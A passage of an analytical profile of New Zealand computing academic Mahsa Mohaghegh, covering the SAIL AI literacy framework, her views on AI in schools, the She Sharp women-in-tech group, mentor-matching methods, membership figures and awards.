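AI++ goes beyond literacy and is where specialist knowledge begins. The levels have no fixed ages, though the upper ones suit older learners. Learners are expected to think critically from level 1, where they learn that AI can affect some groups worse than others, and by level 3 they assess systems for fairness. The framework includes Indigenous perspectives throughout, and teachers and students use the same version.

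The panel had only 17 experts, a small number for a framework meant to apply everywhere. Eleven were from New Zealand, and 12 had worked with AI for five years or less. MacCallum and colleagues acknowledge the panel's small size and lack of Asian perspectives. They set no numerical threshold for agreement, and they decided among themselves whether to keep statements the panel had ranked low.

After the final round, they moved the fourth level outside AI literacy following wider feedback, then released *The Scaffolded AI Literacy (SAIL) Framework for Education* (2024). They later renamed levels and added competencies. The current version is based on the panel's advice, but the panel never approved it. The study did not test whether students who follow the framework learn more than others.

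### Curriculum group, AI Forum and UNESCO

In September 2024, AUT announced that Mohaghegh had joined a group contributing to the technology section of the refreshed New Zealand Curriculum. She had published research in 2023 on professional development for digital technology teachers.

Her most prominent national role is chair of the AI Forum. It is unclear when she became chair, but she probably held the role by February 2026. The New Zealand National Commission for UNESCO's *Dr Mahsa McCauley announced as Communication and Information Commissioner* describes her as chair, and AUT reported on 3 February that she had been appointed commissioner.

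The Forum dates from 2017 and had 255 members in June 2025, according to the AI Forum's *Member's Update* (2025). Businesses made up 75% of them, individuals and non-governmental organisations 12%, government bodies 8% and academia 5%. About 200 volunteers help to produce its reports and events. Mohaghegh, an academic, chairs the Forum, which promotes the economic opportunities of AI and works to help society adapt to it.

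The AI Forum's AI Blueprint for Aotearoa, first published in July 2024, is a set of proposals intended to align industry and government policy. It is not government policy. The Forum's *May wrap + what's next* (2026) describes a new edition, with goals for 2030 that include wider adoption of AI, better management of its risks and more skilled workers. The Forum also added workstreams on public trust and sustainable AI.

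Geri Harris, also of AUT, led the Blueprint's education work for two years. It aims for New Zealand to lead the world in "equitable, AI-enabled education" by 2030. That is far off by the Blueprint's own figures, which AUT quotes. Only 2.7% of workers have built AI into the way they work, and 79% of employers do not know how to set up AI training. Mohaghegh contributed as chair, but the Blueprint is a collective document, so it is a poor guide to her personal views.

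Education minister Erica Stanford named Mohaghegh Communication and Information Commissioner on the UNESCO national commission, which advises the government on the work of the UN's education, science and culture agency. In the SAIL paper, published the following month, MacCallum and colleagues criticise UNESCO's use of separate AI competency frameworks for teachers and students. They argue that the division confuses knowing about AI with knowing how to teach with it. They also worry that the student framework's complexity could leave many learners behind.

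### Her case to MPs on AI in education

Mohaghegh set out her own position in July 2026, when she spoke as an AUT academic at the Parliamentary Science Forum, where researchers brief MPs. Royal Society Te Apārangi, New Zealand's national academy, published her remarks in *AI*. She started from the claim that about 86% of students worldwide already use AI in their studies, but gave no source for it. She argued that since students had not waited for a policy, the choice was between guiding the change and letting it happen without guidance.

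Her greatest concern was inequality between schools. She feared that well-funded schools would buy good tools, training and safeguards, while poorer ones would use whatever was free, without supervision. She wanted public money to go to schools according to need instead of to whichever applied first, and to pay for training and infrastructure before tools.

She also asked for clear rules on what data companies may collect from children, where they store it and how long they keep it, with a firm limit on using it to train commercial models. Children cannot meaningfully consent, and many of the tools come from overseas. New Zealand will not build the leading models, but it can refuse to buy products that break its rules. She wanted Māori data governance settled as part of this from the start.

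Mohaghegh said that banning AI in schools until the rules are ready "only drives use underground", and proposed interim guidance now with firm policy soon after. This is a good argument against a general ban, because a school can't control what students do at home, but it is weaker against narrow bans. A school can keep AI out of a supervised exam, and her own proposal to refuse unsafe products is a ban on those products.

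Mohaghegh called AI detectors unreliable and wanted teachers to mark the process of doing the work as well as the result. If a chatbot could complete an assignment by itself, she said, "the assignment was the problem". That goes too far, because students may still need to write simple essays and solve algebra problems in order to learn, even if a chatbot can do both. Chatbots can also produce notes and early drafts, so to mark the process, teachers would probably need to watch some of the work or question students about it, which takes time. Mohaghegh expects AI to save teachers time on marking and administration, but she did not estimate how much.

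She also wanted AI literacy to be compulsory and taught within existing subjects, so that every child leaves school able to question what an AI produces. SAIL gives schools a possible sequence for teaching this, but does not yet include evidence of results. AUT reports that students became more confident in understanding and explaining AI through Day of AI Aotearoa, a schools programme featured in the Blueprint. This is mildly encouraging, but students can be confident and still miss a wrong answer. A trial that tested them on real AI errors before and after lessons would provide better evidence for making AI literacy compulsory.

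Finally, she argued that education authorities should lead but share the work. Privacy regulators would handle data, for example, and other agencies would handle internet access and purchasing. She warned that agencies miss problems when nobody is responsible for the whole, but she did not say who should be. Mitchell (2026) reports in *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* that, two months later, other New Zealand academics called for a national AI office or institute. They were concerned with harms such as deepfakes and discrimination, and were not responding to her. Still, her plan needs someone to coordinate the agencies she listed, and such an office could do it.

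## She Sharp, programmes for women in technology, and awards

Mohaghegh began trying to bring more women into computing over a decade before she briefed MPs on AI in schools. She usually starts by pointing out how few girls consider the field. In 2018 she said that only 3% of New Zealand's 15-year-old girls did, according to CIO New Zealand's *NZ makes significant inroads in improving gender balance* (2018), and argued that schools should teach computer science and engineering from primary level.

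### Where the figures come from

The origin of the 3% figure is uncertain. *Small Organisation Excellence Award*, Diversity Works New Zealand's profile of She Sharp, attributes it to a 2017 survey, but the industry body NZTech was already using it two years earlier. NZTech's *Advancing Women to Provide Needed Tech Sector Skills* (2015) gives no source and states the figure as 3% of all 15-year-olds in the summary but 3% of girls in the main text. NZTech repeated the girls-only version in *Substantial opportunities for women seeking tech jobs* (2017), published on Scoop.

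The 3% figure is probably correct for all 15-year-olds rather than for girls alone. On average across OECD countries, 0.4% of girls and 4.8% of boys expected to become ICT professionals, according to the OECD's *What kind of careers in science do 15-year-old boys and girls expect* (2017), or 2.6% overall if there were equal numbers of each. New Zealand's girls may have been unusually interested in ICT, or the question may have covered more jobs, but 3% of girls would be more than seven times the OECD average. Mohaghegh may have understated the problem.

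In *Promoting Equality In The Future of Tech*, Mohaghegh (2021) still put women at 23% of people in IT jobs, which matches the figure NZTech took from the 2013 census. She also put women at 20% of the workforce in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and 13% in engineering, but gave no source for either figure.

In the 2013 census, women held 28% of tech sector jobs, including roles such as marketing and human resources. NZTech put their share at 27% in 2017, and TechWomen's *Celebrating 2025 looking ahead to an exciting 2026* (2025) put it at 29%. The definitions may differ, but there is little sign of change over those 12 years.

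Mohaghegh mainly blames perception for the shortage of women in computing. In St. Bonaventure University's interview *Women in Cybersecurity and STEM*, she gave the examples of parents who tell a daughter that computing is for boys, films in which the expert is a man in a hoodie, and job advertisements for a "ninja coder". She recalled teaching a class of 250 with only 10 women. That class seems to have been unusually male, since women made up 31% of ICT students in 2015, according to Ministry of Education figures quoted by CIO New Zealand.

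Her degree may be evidence that these attitudes vary between countries. She told Auckland NZ that women outnumbered men during her bachelor's degree in Iran, but Diversity Works New Zealand describes her as being in the minority from that degree onwards.

She Sharp's own community puts less weight on childhood. The group's *Impact Report* (2024) includes a survey on the main barriers women face in the industry. The most common answer was that other people underestimate women's expertise (43%), followed by finding a first job (27%). Only 3% chose gender bias at a young age. The survey covered women already interested in technology and missed girls who gave up on it at school, so it doesn't refute Mohaghegh, but it does suggest that getting girls interested isn't enough.

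Mohaghegh also makes a business case, writing that companies with gender-diverse teams consistently outperform the rest. Much of the research that NZTech lists in support of this is correlational. One study of 1,500 large American firms found better performance where women held senior posts, but successful firms may find it easier to recruit and promote women. Her argument from fairness doesn't depend on profits. She argues that because women are half of technology's users, they should have a similar share in developing it.

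### Workshops, events and mentoring

Mohaghegh has been involved since 2013 with Computer Science for High School, a Google programme, and was running its Auckland workshops by about 2014, according to her Global Women profile. Despite the name, the workshops train teachers, including some from primary schools. The teachers learn new skills and take home ready-made lesson plans, according to AUT's *Smoothing the path for women in tech* (2021). This is a sensible use of a small budget, because a teacher can repeat a good lesson with every new class. Some teachers came back each year. Mohaghegh called the workshops an "enormous success", but AUT's article has no figures on what the teachers' students went on to study.

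She Sharp grew out of a Google scholarship that Mohaghegh won in 2013. The scholarship was named after the American computer scientist Anita Borg, who wanted women to make up half of the technology workforce by 2020. Mohaghegh told Auckland NZ that a film about Borg's life "brought me to tears". In 2014 she started a group of 20 to 25 people in Auckland and launched it at an event with the software company Orion Health. The name, often written She#, is a play on the programming language C#.

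She Sharp began with networking for university students, then added training and support for women already in the industry. Volunteers run it, and technology companies host or sponsor the events. At a typical event, women describe their work, including its difficulties, and then everyone does a practical activity in teams. School students, university students and professionals often attend together, so a student may meet someone who can later help her find a job.

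In one school workshop, Mohaghegh asked the girls whether they liked coding, and they said no. They liked music, so she suggested making a piano instead. Within 45 minutes they had built a piano app they could play on a phone, and she then told them they had been coding. The exercise directly addresses the perception problem, though it can't show how long the girls' interest lasted.

She Sharp expanded to Wellington in 2015 and to Hamilton in 2023, when it also started Inspire Her, an event for Māori and Pasifika school students. According to She Sharp, it worked in a primary school for the first time in June 2026, eight years after Mohaghegh called for computing lessons for primary school children.

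By about 2018 she was also AUT's director of women in technology. AUT Women in Tech tries to keep women in their courses by building a community among them and introducing them to people in industry. Its mentors are academics and professionals who volunteer to discuss decisions, help students set goals and introduce them to others, according to AUT's *Mentorship*. In 2021 Mohaghegh described the mentoring as a new programme for undergraduates and postgraduates in their first year, although her later study of it gives 2019 as the starting date.

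She Sharp has a separate mentoring programme. Applicants describe their background, goals and preferred industry, and the team pairs them with a mentor in about a week. The two then meet at least three times over three months, according to She Sharp's *Mentorship Programme*. Elsewhere She Sharp calls the programme "AI-matched", but the mentorship page describes a team reviewing each profile and doesn't mention AI.

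### Matching mentees with mentors

At AUT, staff at first paired students and mentors by hand, which took longer as the programme grew. In *Comparison of a Rule-Based Heuristic and a Linear Programming Model*, Marshall and Mohaghegh (2025) automated the pairing, using attributes of the mentees and mentors. They compared a rule-based heuristic, which is a set of simple steps that usually gives a good answer, with linear programming, a mathematical method that finds the best answer by a chosen measure.

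This example, with invented names, scores and rules, illustrates the difference. Suppose the organisers score each possible pair out of 10 for shared subjects and career interests.

| Mentee | Kim | Lena | Moana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Bella | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Chloe | 4 | 5 | 4 |

A simple rule is to go down the list and give each mentee the best mentor still free. Anna gets Kim (9), Bella gets Lena (3) and Chloe gets Moana (4), for a total of 16. But Anna would have been almost as happy with Lena, while Kim was the only good match for Bella.

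A linear program considers all the pairs together. Let sᵢⱼ be the score for mentee i with mentor j, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the program pairs them and 0 if it doesn't. The objective is to make this total as large as possible:

total = s₁₁x₁₁ + s₁₂x₁₂ + … + s₃₃x₃₃

The constraints keep the answer practical:

xᵢ₁ + xᵢ₂ + xᵢ₃ = 1 for each mentee i

x₁ⱼ + x₂ⱼ + x₃ⱼ ≤ 1 for each mentor j

Every mentee therefore gets one mentor, and no mentor gets more than one mentee. If a mentor could take two mentees, the organisers would change her limit to two. Linear programming also allows fractions, such as half of Kim's time for Anna, but this type of problem always has a best solution in whole numbers.

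Here the best solution pairs Anna with Lena (8), Bella with Kim (8) and Chloe with Moana (4), for a total of 20. Anna loses one point and Bella gains five. With three people on each side, there are only six arrangements to check. With 30 on each side, there are about 2.7 × 10³² arrangements, but a solver can find the best one without listing them all.

The organisers can also reach 20 with a better rule, by first placing Bella, who has only one good option, and then Anna and Chloe. Wheeler (2024) gives a similar example in *Matching mentors to mentees using OR-tools*, with two mentors and four mentees. Filling one mentor's places first gives a total of 1.4, while filling the other's first gives 1.5, the best possible.

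Marshall and Mohaghegh found that their heuristic did nearly as well as the linear program. On real data from the AUT programme, both methods beat manual matching on several measures. They recommend the heuristic as simple and easy to understand. This helps when a student asks why she got a particular mentor. Speed is unlikely to be an advantage, since a computer can solve a matching problem of this size almost instantly.

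Better matching may not lead to better careers. The scores depend on which attributes the organisers choose and how much weight they give them, and a pair with a high score may still not get on. To find out whether the matching helps, AUT would need to check whether well-matched students are more likely to finish their degrees or find jobs in technology.

### She Sharp's size and results

She Sharp has published very different figures for its size, partly because it counts different things.

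| Date | Members or community | Wider count |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | More than 1,000 members | About 4,000 people reached |
| January 2024 | 1,500 members | More than 8,000 women supported |
| September 2024 | Community of more than 3,000 | More than 5,000 event attendees |
| 2026 | 3,500 members | 98 events |

The 2021 and January 2024 figures come from She Sharp's awards page, those for September 2024 from its *Impact Report*, and the latest from its home page. Membership is unlikely to have doubled in the eight months to September 2024, so the "community" probably includes people who had not joined as members. A preview copy of She Sharp's website gives 2,000 members for 2022, which conflicts with the 1,500 reported two years later.

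The total of 5,000 attendees probably counts many people more than once, since 41% of attendees in 2024 had been to an event before. Registrations overstate attendance. At the seven events in 2024 with clear figures for both, 549 of the 757 people who registered turned up, or about 73%.

The mentoring figures are harder to reconcile. In 2024, the programme's first year according to the *Impact Report*, 49 people expressed interest in having a mentor. She Sharp now claims more than 350 mentees, so either the programme has grown very quickly or the total includes applicants who never had a mentor. The preview copy dates the programme to 2018, which would make 350 more plausible but contradicts the report.

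These counts show that volunteers have kept a busy programme going for 12 years, but they don't measure its effect on careers. The best evidence of that effect is a handful of individual stories, such as those of an accountant who moved into data science after joining and a school student who won a She Sharp app-design challenge and became a software developer. Mohaghegh also reports that some high school girls had not considered technology until they came to an event. The events may well have helped, but people who join a group for women in technology are already more likely than most to work in the field.

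Useful connections were the top benefit in She Sharp's post-event survey, at 48%, followed by a better understanding of career opportunities, at 28%. The report doesn't give the number of respondents or track what they did next. The home page also lists 500 "career success stories" without defining them. The figure was already more than 500 on a preview copy from She Sharp that listed 84 events, so it doesn't seem to be a running count.

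On its mentorship page, She Sharp cites research that mentees are five times more likely to be promoted, and mentors six times, but it doesn't identify the research. Even if the numbers are right, mentoring may not be the reason, because ambitious people may be more likely both to seek a mentor and to be promoted.

In 2015 NZTech found more than 70 programmes for technology skills, most of them small and poorly funded. It concluded that most of those for women were in effect support networks that would not change women's overall opportunities. It still endorsed She Sharp for developing future talent and encouraging women. The women She Sharp surveyed valued the connections, and a support network can be worth having even if it doesn't change national figures. But She Sharp's stated mission is to close the gender gap, and it has not published evidence that it is doing so. It could start by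 following attendees for several years and comparing them with similar women who never attended.

### Awards

The awards below are the main ones that Mohaghegh and She Sharp have won. The 2013 and 2020 awards appear in her biography from ICSE, a software engineering conference.

| Year | Award | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Westpac Women of Influence Awards, Emerging Leader | Mohaghegh |
| 2019 | Diversity Awards NZ, Small Organisation Excellence Award | She Sharp |
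| 2019 | YWCA Equal Pay Awards, Champion Award | Mohaghegh |
| 2020 | Massey University Distinguished Alumni Award | Mohaghegh |
| 2022 | New Zealand Women in Security Awards, best industry initiative for diversity | She Sharp |
| 2023 | New Zealand Women in Security Awards, Unsung Hero | Mohaghegh |

Mohaghegh received the 2013 award before She Sharp existed. Global Women links it to her promotion of technology careers to young women, which she had already begun. In 2019 the judges of the Diversity Awards praised She Sharp's volunteers for five years of work with schools, universities and employers, and for the resulting growth in events. The activity figures support this recognition of effort and reach.

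The YWCA's Champion Award is for a person who drives equal pay in an organisation. AUT's *Dr Mahsa Mohaghegh wins Equal Pay Award* (2019) gives broader reasons for her win, citing her work on the shortage of women in STEM, her advocacy for diversity and her founding of She Sharp. AUT doesn't describe any work by her on pay itself. According to She Sharp, the Unsung Hero award recognised her voluntary work and promotion of diversity.

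Her biographies differ on the 2018 New Zealander of the Year award. She was one of ten people chosen from 1,118 nominations, according to Scoop's *Shortlist for 2018 New Zealander of the Year*. The judges then cut the list to three, and she was not among them, as Scoop's *Finalists for 2018 New Zealander of the Year* (2018) shows. She was therefore a semi-finalist, the term Massey University used for the ten in *Freshwater ecologist nominated for national award* (2018).

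The confusion may have begun with Newshub's *Shortlisted candidates named for Kiwibank New Zealander of the Year Award* (2017), which called all ten "finalists". ICSE's biography does the same. academyEX's *Dr. Mahsa McCauley (Mohaghegh)* goes further, stating that she has been a finalist three times, but gives no years. That count is too high if it includes 2018.
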